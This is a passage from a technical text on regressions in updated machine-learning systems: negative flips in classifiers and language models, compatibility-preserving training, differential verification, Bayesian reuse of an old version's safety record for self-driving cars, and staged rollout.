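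Flips can also cluster. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 cases involve cyclists at dusk, and 60 of the 100 flips are among them. The flip rate is 12% in that group and 0.4% everywhere else. If retraining fixed only ten of the cyclist cases, accuracy in that group fell by ten points while overall accuracy rose by two. A maker can catch this by limiting the flip rate in each scenario group instead of only across the whole test set.

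Small groups need extra recordings. Even if none of the 500 cyclist cases had flipped, the true flip rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence.

### Flips when language models change

Companies that build products on language models face this problem often, because providers release new versions every few months. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied it in models that judge search results, in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. Each model graded how well a passage answered a query from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with human ones on two collections. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the model version.

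The flip rate was 2.3% for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash and 28.0% for the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. The 28.0% must be a share of all cases, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the old model's correct grades. GPT-4o Mini was right in 56% and 60% of cases on the two collections, so losing 28% of its correct grades could have lowered accuracy by only about 16 points, but accuracy fell by 20 points or more. GPT-5 Mini therefore misgraded nearly half of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

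Anyone checking the average would have noticed that failure. The regressions in the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 were harder to see. Accuracy rose from 23% to 36% on one collection and from 24% to 41% on the other, but 6.7% of cases got worse. Going back would have made more cases worse, because in 21.8% of cases Llama 3 is wrong and Llama 3.1 is right. An operator who withdraws an upgrade should therefore also expect some correct answers to become wrong.

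The flip rate also depends on how a product uses the model. When the model graded each passage against a list of questions instead of directly, the flip rate for GPT-5 Mini fell from 28.0% to 11.5%, but the same change raised the rate for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash from 4.8% to 11.5%. A provider's test results are therefore a poor substitute for testing the new model inside the product. The same applies to the components around the model. *RAGFlip* (2026), for example, counts flips query by query when an operator replaces the retriever, which finds documents for the model to use.

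A model that samples its answers may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, even if it hasn't been updated. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each and counted only changes larger than the variation between runs. Qwen 3's average accuracy was 2.8 points higher, but it did reliably better on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, which would matter to a law firm that chose it for its higher average.

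Cacioli's check against chance compared the number of Qwen losses with the number found after shuffling the version labels, and it did not confirm the losses. But swapping the labels on a question reverses a change without removing it, so the check mainly shows whether losses outnumber gains. The size of the changes is better evidence, because at least half of the changed Qwen questions changed by at least nine answers out of ten, which is hard to explain by chance.

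The paper gives conflicting totals of 426 and 591 changed questions between Llama 3 and 3.1, so its exact rates are unreliable. Compared with repeated runs, the usual single run missed 42% of the reliable changes for this pair, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable.

Software that recognised likely flips in service could send those requests to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested possible warning signals on six updates, including the new model's confidence and how far its output probabilities had moved. The best signal varied with the task and the update. In three trials, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. The better signal in each trial caught 29% to 40% of the flips, but the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.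 Only one trial produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of 164 programming problems.

### Training the new version to keep old successes

Engineers can reduce flips before release by penalising the new network during training when it departs from the old one. Ordinary distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, applies this penalty everywhere and so encourages the new network to copy old mistakes. Yan and colleagues' positive-congruent training gives more weight to examples that the old network got right. It minimises

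ordinary training loss + the sum over all examples *i* of (*α* + *βcᵢ*)*Dᵢ*

where *cᵢ* is 1 if the old network got example *i* right and 0 if it did not, and *Dᵢ* is the distance between the two networks' outputs. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, the settings in their main tests, an old success counts six times as much as an old mistake.

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) instead set out to train the most accurate new model whose flip rate stays below a chosen limit. Training cannot enforce that limit directly, because the number of flips does not change smoothly with the weights. They therefore replaced the limit with a distillation penalty on examples that the model being trained currently flips.

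Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, act after training. They start training from the old weights, then mix the two sets:

final weights = *α* × old weights + (1 − *α*) × new weights

A larger *α* brings back more of the old behaviour, and engineers can adjust it without retraining.

A fourth method is an ensemble, which either averages several networks, as Prastalo and Jablonka did, or combines their votes. The table compares each method with ordinary retraining on the same task.

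| Method and test | Flip rate without → with | Accuracy without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent training, same image network trained again | 6.44% → 2.35% | 69.7% → 69.5% |
| Positive-congruent training, larger image network and more data | 3.56% → 2.44% | 76.2% → 72.1% |
| Ensembles of 16 image networks | 6.44% → 1.70% | 69.7% → 74.0% |
| Constrained distillation, average of seven language tasks | 4.31% → 2.99% | 84.1% → 85.8% |
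| Ensembles of five models, same seven tasks | 4.31% → 1.90% | 84.1% → 85.4% |
| Weight interpolation, voice-assistant requests, more training data | 3.3% → 1.4% | 83.4% → 83.4% |
| Weight interpolation, news articles, one topic added | 3.5% → 3.6% | 87.9% → 87.6% |

Positive-congruent training lowers accuracy only slightly when little else changes between versions. But in the larger upgrade, it reduced flips by 1.1 points while lowering accuracy by 4.1 points, which few makers would accept. The ensembles improved both figures, but running 16 networks takes about 16 times as much computing as running one. In Yan and colleagues' test, the old version was also an ensemble, so the result may not hold for a maker whose current version is a single network.

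The language results vary between tasks in ways the average doesn't show. Distillation's largest reduction in flip rate came on a task with only about 300 test cases. On another task, with 9,800 cases, distillation raised the flip rate from 3.56% to 4.32%.

Weight interpolation looks most practical for regular retraining on more data, since it needs no extra computation in service. It works only if the old and new weights are close enough to mix, so Schumann and colleagues start training from the old weights. It did not help when they added a fourth news topic, but it did reduce flips when they added classes to their other two data sets. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes flips as most likely when classes are added. Its method keeps the old classes well separated, but may leave the network worse at recognising the new ones.

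### Cases that become easier to disrupt

After an update, a network may still recognise a lorry in every recorded image but be easier to fool with a small change to one of them. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) call this a robustness negative flip in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They count one when an attack program, limited to changes of a permitted size, fails to fool the old network but fools the new one.

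Researchers compared seven image classifiers trained to resist attacks that alter an image's pixels to cause errors. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Even when the new classifier was more robust on average than the old one, between about 2% and 6% of the 2,000 test images became newly vulnerable. In one update, the share of images that the attacker could get misclassified fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.3% of all images became newly vulnerable.

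Across ten updates, positive-congruent training reduced ordinary flips by 1.6 points on average but increased robustness flips by 11.1 points. This may be partly because it fine-tuned the classifiers on ordinary images, without attacks. Angioni and colleagues' own method, which adds attacks to the training, reduced robustness flips by only 0.2 points on average. A maker who uses any of these training methods should therefore measure both kinds of flip. Failing to find an attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a proven robustness radius.

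### Bounding the difference over a whole region

Tests on recorded cases leave gaps between the cases. For small networks, engineers can instead prove how far the new version's output can differ from the old one's anywhere in a region of inputs. Two networks are *ε*-equivalent on a region if

|*f*new(*x*) − *f*old(*x*)| < *ε* for every input *x* in the region

Suppose engineers have proved that a small learned speed controller brakes at 5.3 m/s² or more at every distance from 30 to 45 m and every speed from 18 to 22 m/s, and the safety argument requires at least 5 m/s². If the retrained controller's output never differs from the old one's by more than 0.2 m/s², it brakes at 5.1 m/s² or more, and the safety argument still holds. If the difference could reach 0.4 m/s², the new controller may still be safe, but the engineers need a separate proof.

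It is difficult to get a tight bound on how much the two versions' outputs differ. Suppose one unit in the old network multiplies the distance by 2.00, and retraining changes this to 2.01. Both units receive the same distance, so their outputs differ by 0.01 times that distance, which is at most 0.45 for distances from 30 to 45 m. An engineer who treats the output ranges as unrelated, with 60 to 90 for the old unit and 60.3 to 90.45 for the new one, can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 30.45.

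Differential verification applies this idea layer by layer. If *h* and *h*′ are the old and new values entering a layer, and *W* and *W*′ are its old and new weights, then

*W*′*h*′ − *Wh* = *W*′(*h*′ − *h*) + (*W*′ − *W*)*h*

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. The bound stays tight if retraining changed the weights only slightly. It is much less useful if the maker trained the new network from scratch, because the two sets of weights may have little in common.

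*ReluDiff* (2020) compared an early tool of this kind with two general verifiers, allowing 30 minutes per problem on up to ten processor threads. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) developed a newer tool, VeryDiff, in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. On networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN, VeryDiff had a median speed-up of more than 300 times over a leading general verifier. These networks were pruned versions of a reference network, so their weights were closely related.

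Classifiers are harder to compare, because where the old network is almost undecided between "lorry" and "road", a tiny difference between the versions can change the label. Teuber and colleagues found that differential methods do not help to prove that both versions give the same label throughout a region, and proved that this problem is as hard in the worst case as verifying a single network. They therefore require the same label only where the old network is confident, so the result is only as reliable as the confidence score. Their tool proved more than four times as many of these cases as the general verifier.

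Network size is the main obstacle to formal comparison, as it is to robustness proofs. Researchers often test verifiers on collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. The smaller image network in Yan and colleagues' tests has about 12 million weights. For now, a carmaker might use formal comparison on a small speed controller but would have to rely on flip counts for a camera network.

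### Reusing the old proof

When a bound on the difference between the old and new networks is too loose, the old proof may still save engineers work on a new one. A verifier splits a problem into cases until each is small enough to prove, and these splits form a tree. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a verifier that starts from the old network's tree instead of the undivided problem. It also uses the old proof to judge which splits were useful, and changes the tree accordingly.

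Suppose the old proof ended with 64 cases, reached by repeatedly splitting a case in two. The verifier examined 127 cases in all, including the 63 it split. If the same 64 cases are still easy to prove for the new network, an incremental verifier can start with them and do about half the work. This only works if the two networks have the same architecture.

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also reuses failures by first looking for a counterexample in the branch where the old network broke the requirement. This could quickly show that a retrained controller still has a known fault. The time saved depends on how much the weights changed, so it will probably be greatest for small corrections.

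Sometimes the network stays the same but what needs to be verified changes, as when a maker wants to approve the old controller for higher speeds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a method that records combinations of conditions ruled out by earlier searches, and explains when a later search can safely skip them.

### Repairing a controller without breaking it

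Engineers often retrain a controller to correct a known fault, but the correction can break something else. In 2024, Lu and colleagues studied how to repair a controller while preserving the cases it already handles.

Suppose engineers divide the possible starting distances and speeds into 1,000 small regions and prove that the old controller stops safely from 900 of them. After ordinary retraining, the controller stops safely from 80 of the remaining 100 regions but no longer does so from 30 of the original 900, a net gain of 50. Under a preservation rule, the engineers would reject this version. They might accept another that adds only 40 safe regions if it still stops safely from all 900.

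Unlike *ε*-equivalence, this rule preserves the safe result, not the exact braking command. The repaired controller may brake earlier or more gently than the old one as long as it stops in time.

If checking the rule takes two seconds per region, checking all 900 regions takes half an hour for one candidate and more than six days for 300. Engineers can shorten this by rejecting most candidates in simulation and running the full proof only on the best. The proof covers only the regions and the model of the car that the engineers chose, so it does not rule out a flip on an icy road if they left icy roads out.

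### When the old behaviour was wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that keeping a new version close to the old one also keeps the old one's errors. Yan and colleagues' results support this. In their simplest test, ordinary retraining broke 6.44% of cases and fixed 6.39%. With positive-congruent training, the new network broke 2.35% and fixed only 2.12%, a figure inferred from its accuracy. The method removed good changes about as often as bad ones, even though it gave extra weight to cases the old network got right.

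Positive-congruent training, which aims to keep a new version from breaking cases the old one got right, also gives up some improvements. This loss may not matter much when a maker retrains the same network on the same data, since neither version is better overall, but it matters more in a real upgrade. When Yan and colleagues moved to a larger network, ordinary retraining fixed 9.3% of cases and broke 4.9%. Positive-congruent training fixed 6.6% and broke 2.9%, so it gave up nearly three improvements for every two new errors it avoided.

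*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar choice for a model that answers questions about images. The upgrade was meant to make the model decline questions that have no valid answer. Zhang's method leaves the model unchanged and can only replace an answer with "none of the above". It raised correct refusals on unanswerable questions from 55% to 74%. On 5,626 answerable questions, it lost eight correct answers and could not fix any wrong ones. Ordinary training to refuse raised correct refusals to 87%, but lost 140 correct answers and fixed 33 wrong ones. The better choice depends on whether a wrong answer to an impossible question does more harm than a needless refusal.

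The maker of the motorway car wants to keep the old controller's record of stopping for lorries but not its tendency to wait too long at junctions. If the maker required similar outputs everywhere, the new planner would also wait too long. The maker could instead set a strict limit on negative flips for collisions, require the new version to stop safely wherever the old one did, and let the planner choose when to pull out, provided that it leaves a safe gap. The maker must also check its test labels. If they mark every long wait as correct, each improvement at a junction will appear as a negative flip.

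## How much the old version's safety record counts for the new one

Testing on ten thousand recorded cases can reveal a hundred negative flips, but it will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in ten million miles. Evidence about such rare failures comes mainly from years of use, which only the old version has had. A carmaker that retrains its planner has to decide how much of the old version's record it can still rely on.

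### What failure-free miles can prove

Suppose every mile carries the same chance *p* of a fatal crash, regardless of what happened earlier. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *pn* reaches about 3. So after *n* miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that *p* is at most about 3/*n*. For three million miles, that limit is about one fatal crash per million miles.

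The 95% means that a more dangerous car would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. To get the probability that the car is this safe, which is a different figure, an assessor also needs some judgement of how safe it was likely to be before the test.

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study calculated that a self-driving car would need 275 million fatality-free miles to show that it is at least as safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses that study as its benchmark. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles, and a single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Strictly, retraining the car's planner at any point would reset the mileage count to zero.

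Aviation has an even harder target. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, cite the rule that a catastrophic failure should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours. For software, Western aviation regulators accept evidence of good development practice instead. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing, though usually on systems with less extreme targets. Good practice is weaker evidence for learned components, because they can't be traced step by step from requirement to code.

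Industry has long given some weight to old safety records. In a proven-in-use argument, a maker presents a component's long service as evidence that it is safe in similar use. In a no-worse-than argument, the maker shows that a changed system is at least as safe as an accepted one. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) find versions of these arguments in functional-safety standards, railway rules and American medical-device regulation. None of them specifies how much a belief that the change was harmless should reduce new testing, so in practice assessors tend to either reuse the whole record or discard it.

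### Inference from a partial belief

Bayesian inference is a middle option. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new car, and when there are no failures to learn from, the answer depends heavily on the prior the assessor chose.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, requires much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, the assessor supplies four numbers:

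- *p*, the failure rate that the car has to beat, here the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile;
- *ε*, the stricter rate that the engineers aimed for, here a hundred times lower;
- *θ*, the assessor's confidence before road testing that the car meets *ε*;
- *pₗ*, the best rate that any car could achieve given that tyres burst and engines fail, here 10⁻¹⁵.

Infinitely many prior distributions fit these numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. For a failure-free record, that distribution gives the car a probability *θ* of failing at exactly *ε* and a probability 1 − *θ* of failing at a rate only just worse than *p*. A car that is only just too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose by testing. After *n* failure-free miles,

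confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With *θ* = 0.9, confidence starts at 90% and reaches 95% after 69 million miles. This is a quarter of the RAND figure because the driving only has to halve the assessor's doubt, from 10% to 5%. With *θ* = 0.1, reaching 95% takes 476 million miles. A prior belief can therefore save a lot of driving, but the assessor needs strong evidence for it, such as a verified fallback that doesn't rely on learning.

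One fatality changes the result drastically. Zhao and colleagues' formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles in total for *θ* = 0.9. The assessor has not ruled out that a car meeting its target is almost perfect, and such a car would hardly ever have a fatal crash. In the worst case, the crash is therefore strong evidence that the car is dangerous.

The method is more practical for modest targets. If a company wants to show that a software agent makes no more than one wrong payment in 1,000, and the company is already 90% confident that the agent makes no more than one in 10,000, the agent needs to make about 830 correct payments in a row. Under the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 3,000.

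### Adding a second version

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a version change. Let *X* be the old version's unknown failure rate and *Y* the new version's. The assessor has confidence *θ* that the old version met its target, *X* ≤ *ε*, and confidence *φ* that the new version is no worse, *Y* ≤ *X*. The old version has driven *n*ₐ miles and the new one *n*ᵦ, both without a fatality.

These beliefs leave open many joint prior distributions, which assign probabilities to pairs of failure rates. If *θ* + *φ* is more than 1, the least favourable one has three possibilities:

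| Possibility | Old version's rate | New version's rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the target | *ε* | *ε* | *θ* + *φ* − 1 |
| Both are just too dangerous | *p* | *p* | 1 − *θ* |
| The old one is almost perfect, the new one just too dangerous | *pₗ* | *p* | 1 − *φ* |

The assessor's two doubts never overlap here, so they add up. Doubts of 10% about the old version and 20% about the update leave only 70% for the case in which both are safe. The assessor then multiplies each prior probability by the chance that such a pair of versions would have produced the two clean records:

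*G* = (*θ* + *φ* − 1)(1 − *ε*)^(*n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ)

*D* = (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^(*n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ)

*W* = (1 − *φ*)(1 − *pₗ*)^*n*ₐ (1 − *p*)^*n*ᵦ

confidence that the new version is safe enough = *G* / (*G* + *D* + *W*)

Miles driven by the old version reduce *D*, because a dangerous old version would probably have had a fatality by now. They hardly affect *W*, which covers the case where the old version was excellent and the update spoiled it. Only miles driven by the new version can reduce *W*. If *θ* + *φ* is 1 or less, the worst case leaves no confidence, however long the records are.

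Suppose *θ* is 0.9 and the old version has driven the 69 million miles that brought it to 95% confidence. The formula gives these results for the new version:

| *φ* | Confidence before the new version drives | New miles needed for 95% | New miles needed if the old version had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 69 million |
| 0.99 | 94% | 19 million | 79 million |
| 0.9 | 84% | 117 million | 144 million |
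| 0.8 | 74% | 177 million | 194 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the requirement for *φ* = 0.8 as about 170 million miles, slightly less than their formula gives. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, every old mile counts as a new one. A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement.

### Why 80% confidence can be worse than starting again

The last row looks paradoxical because the new version needs about 170 million miles when the old one needed only 69 million, even though the new version is probably no worse and its predecessor has a clean record.

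The difference comes from the assessor's initial beliefs. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met a target a hundred times stricter than the human rate, but has no such direct belief about the new version, only that it is probably no worse than a version that probably met the target. In the worst case, this gives 70% confidence instead of 90%, and the new miles have to make up the difference.

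The old record still helps a little. The 69 million old miles reduce the new miles needed by 17 million if *φ* = 0.8, and by 60 million if *φ* = 0.99. The new version needs fewer miles than the old one did only if *φ* is above about 0.95.

A maker might therefore prefer to ignore the old version's record and assess the new one from scratch. Zhao and colleagues reply that discarding knowledge may be unwise, though comparing the two results can be informative. The figure of 69 million miles for starting again holds only if the assessor has separate grounds for 90% confidence in the new version. Verification of the old planner does not provide those grounds, because retraining may have undone whatever the engineers verified. A maker that has verified the new version just as thoroughly should use that evidence.

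### When a good record counts against the update

More miles on the old version usually help. With *φ* = 0.99 and about 93 million clean miles on the old version, the new version needs none of its own. With 600 million, confidence in the new version is nearly 99% before it has driven.

Beyond a certain point, more clean miles from the old version lower confidence in the new one. After 30 billion clean old miles, confidence in an untested new version would be only 77%. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. A car that exactly met the target would average one fatality in about 9.2 billion miles, so it would probably have had about three in 30 billion. The clean record therefore suggests that the old version was far better than its target. In the worst-case prior, an almost perfect old version appears only alongside a dangerous new one, so evidence that the old version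 is almost perfect is also evidence that the new one is dangerous.

This result depends on the assessor having specified so little, because *θ* and *φ* do not rule out an update being most likely to do harm when the old version was outstanding. If the assessor could justify putting the risk of harm at 1% however good the old version was, a longer record could not increase that risk. Few makers will have a record of 30 billion miles, but the example shows that even a superb record for the old version cannot replace evidence about the update.

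### Changed roads and the same software

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a change in operating conditions. In their example, a car drives in one city through autumn and winter, then through spring and summer. Adverse scenarios, such as rain or glare in heavy traffic, make up 14% of driving in the first period and 9% in the second, so they set *φ*, the confidence that the new conditions are no more dangerous, at 0.9. They also assume 80% confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each period, and want to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000.

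In one reported result, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions count as much as about 120 from the new ones. There is a limit to how much the old evidence can count, because no amount of it can remove the doubt about whether the old and new conditions are comparable.

Equating 1,000 old scenarios with 120 new ones is a rough illustration at best. The paper also reports that adding the 1,000 old scenarios to 200 new ones raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, that gain would take about 500 more new scenarios, not 120. The paper omits its proof, so the source of the mismatch is hard to find.

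The example also keeps the car and its software fixed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Keeping the software fixed makes *φ* easier to justify than it would be after retraining, because weather records can show that summer has less rain, but no comparable statistics exist for the side effects of changing a network's weights.

### Logs that omit the type of failure

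All these calculations need an accurate record of what happened. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either lets the car proceed or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, while others record only that the monitor failed.

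Not knowing the type of failure makes no difference while the monitor has no failures, but it can matter enormously after one. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. Without knowing the type of failure, the assessor calculates that about ten billion more correct decisions would restore 95% confidence. Knowing the type raises the figure to about ten trillion. If the assessor must also allow for the possibility that a good monitor would never fail in that way, no number of correct decisions is enough.

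Knowing the types of failures can make the assessor less confident. A log without types combines the rates of needless interventions and missed dangers, which can be very different. A good monitor might sometimes intervene needlessly but almost never miss a danger, so one failure of unknown type fits such a monitor quite well, but a missed danger does not. Salako and Muhammad address this by doing the calculation for every combination of types that the log allows and using the lowest confidence.

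Their results apply only between significant software updates. A maker that retrains every month can use them within each month, but needs something like *φ* to apply one month's evidence to the next.

### Increasing exposure as the record grows

Few makers will drive 69 million test miles before selling anything. They usually start with a small fleet that their initial confidence justifies and, if nothing goes wrong, use its record to justify a larger one. Bishop and colleagues call this process confidence bootstrapping.

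Strigini (2025) gave a simple example of why the first period of use calls for such caution. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident rate of at most one in ten million flights, but the other 10% crash once in a hundred flights. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the 10% chance that the certification was wrong. The example is deliberately extreme, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where an assessment before operation was badly wrong.

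Bootstrapping estimates how much further the fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds a limit that the maker or regulator has accepted. Bishop and colleagues call this distance the confidence horizon. Estimating it is a smaller task than determining whether the car is as safe as a human driver.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the new version will practically never cause a crash, and knows nothing about its failure rate otherwise. After *n* clean miles, the chance of a crash in the next *m* miles is at most the largest value, over all possible crash rates *y*, of

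(1 − *θ*)(e^(−*yn*) − e^(−*y*(*n* + *m*))) / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*yn*))

A car with a very high crash rate would probably have crashed already, and one with a very low rate is unlikely to crash soon, so the worst case is a rate in between. With *θ* = 0.9 and an accepted crash risk of 1%, the next stage can be about 29% of the distance already driven. After a million miles without a crash, the fleet may drive another 290,000. If it completes those without a crash too, the following stage can be about 370,000 miles. Doubling the total distance in one stage would carry a crash risk of up to 2.6%.

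Fleet size determines how long the horizon lasts. A hundred cars that each drive 1,000 miles a month would cover the 290,000 miles in about three months. Two hundred cars would take about six weeks. Bishop and colleagues propose controlling fleet growth so that the risk in each period stays within the limit.

A new version that has driven no miles has a worst-case risk of 10%, and shortening the first stage cannot bring this below 1%. The method therefore cannot start by itself, and the first miles need other protection, such as a driver ready to take over or a gate with a verified fallback. An update also shortens the horizon again, unless the maker can justify counting the old version's miles.

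### Where confidence in an update could come from

The calculations above show that *φ* has to be very high to save much testing, so the maker needs good evidence for it. Past updates could provide some, but even if none of the last 20 made the car less safe, the failure-free formula gives an upper limit of 14% on the share of harmful updates, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 harmless updates, or 25 years of monthly releases. The maker would also have to know that each update was harmless, which it cannot measure for fatal crashes.

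Disengagements, in which a test driver on public roads takes over from the software, are easier to count than serious accidents because they happen far more often. Their rate has tended to fall over time, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using that trend to judge safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes fail to notice a danger. As the software improves, they may also trust it more and react less readily, which would lower the count without making the car safer. Even a real downward trend does not mean that each update was an improvement, since the latest one may have broken the trend without anyone knowing until the next failure.

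To support a higher *φ*, Zhao and colleagues suggest intensive simulation before release, libraries of regression tests, and verification that training respected safety constraints. Low flip rates on safety-critical cases would also help. No published formula converts any of this evidence into a value such as 0.99, so the assessor still has to judge what value is justified.

The car's structure may provide the strongest evidence. If the car has a gate whose limit on crashes holds for every planner, confidence that the update did no harm could be nearly as high as confidence that the gate's assumptions still hold. A gate supported only by a good safety record provides much weaker evidence, because that record was set with the old planner.

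### Objections to the assumption of independence

The formulas treat each mile as an independent trial, but real conditions persist for many miles. A car that copes badly with fog may drive for months without a problem and then fail repeatedly in one evening. When Salako and Zhao (2022) allowed for some doubt about independence in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the conservative confidence rose at first as failure-free tests accumulated, then fell towards zero.

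In the most extreme form of dependence, one success guarantees success on all later tests, so a million successes provide no more information than the first. A dangerous system could then pass every test indefinitely, whereas even a very safe system with independent failures would eventually fail a test. A long enough clean record therefore starts to look like evidence that the tests were too easy or too similar.

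If the assessor allows even a 5% chance that failures cluster, worst-case confidence for the car with *θ* = 0.9 is about 92% after 69 million miles instead of 95%, and it would stay below 95% however far the car drove. This worst case is pessimistic, since no real car's future depends entirely on its first mile. An assessor who could limit how long similar conditions last would get a more useful answer.

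The effect is milder for software that might have no faults. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that confidence in one example, a simple nuclear protection system, levels off instead of falling to zero. They do not expect this to help with self-driving cars, because nobody can plausibly claim that a learned driving system has no faults.

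Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to treating all miles as equally dangerous. In one of his invented examples, a fleet drives 500 miles in five kinds of conditions without an accident. About a quarter of those miles are in the most dangerous kind, although the assessor had expected a tenth. The accident-free record lowers the estimated accident rate for each kind of condition. But the assessor now also expects more driving in the most dangerous kind, so the predicted overall rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 accidents per thousand miles. A model that only counted the 500 accident-free miles would have predicted a lower rate.

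The prediction gets worse only because Popov treats the test miles as evidence of where the cars will drive in future. If the maker had deliberately tested in difficult conditions, that inference would be wrong. The broader objection still holds, and it matters particularly for upgrades. The motorway car's old controller waited at busy junctions, so few of its clean miles involved pulling out into traffic, which the new planner is supposed to do often. Even if the new planner were no worse than the old controller in any situation, it could have more crashes overall because it would spend more time in dangerous situations.

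### Objections to the starting beliefs

The other main criticism is that *θ* and *φ* are opinions. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *θ* on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be as safe as intended. The nuclear power industry has used formal procedures for turning expert judgement into probabilities, and Salako and Muhammad recommend them for software. But few self-driving systems have a long enough history to provide a success rate, and Salako and Zhao describe obtaining sound starting beliefs as an open problem.

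In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that a "conservative" result is cautious only relative to the stated beliefs, the statistical model and the exact claim. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one claim, such as the average failure rate, can give optimistic answers about another, such as the chance that the rate is below a limit. An assessor therefore needs a separate calculation for each claim.

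No calculation can correct an exaggerated belief. Suppose a maker sets *φ* at 0.99 when its evidence justifies only 0.9. It would stop testing the new version after 19 million miles and report 95% confidence, when the correct figure would be 87%. It would need almost 100 million more miles to actually reach 95%.

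## Releasing an upgrade in stages and withdrawing it

Some evidence for an update can come only from using it. A staged release gathers that evidence while limiting the harm a bad version can do. The carmaker first runs the new planner on recorded drives, then in simulation, then on live inputs without letting it control the car. The planner then drives a few cars, and later the whole fleet, while the carmaker monitors the results and keeps the old version ready to restore.

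### Tests in which the new version controls nothing

Replay is the cheapest stage. The maker feeds recorded camera and lidar data to the new planner and compares its choices with the old version's to find negative flips. Replay can cover years of driving quickly, including events that happened only once. But a recording is useful only while the new version does roughly what the old one did. Suppose the old controller waited 12 seconds at a junction and the new planner would pull out after four. From the fourth second on, the recording shows the view from a car that is still waiting. A van that drove past at a steady speed might have had to brake if the car had pulled out, and the recording cannot show whether it would have stopped in time.

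In simulation, software moves the car as the planner directs, and simulated road users respond according to a model of human behaviour. The maker can try thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage on a road. But an inaccurate model can give misleading results. For example, if simulated drivers always brake for a car that pulls out, a reckless planner will look safe.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, combines road testing with simulation. When a test driver takes over on a public road, engineers simulate what would have happened if the software had kept control. This helps them distinguish needless takeovers from those that prevented a crash.

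In shadow mode, the old version drives while the new planner receives the same live data, and the car records the planner's proposals without acting on them. This can reveal problems that old recordings miss, such as a planner that runs too slowly on the car's own computer or a recent sensor update that changed its inputs. The maker also learns how often the two versions disagree in current traffic and weather.

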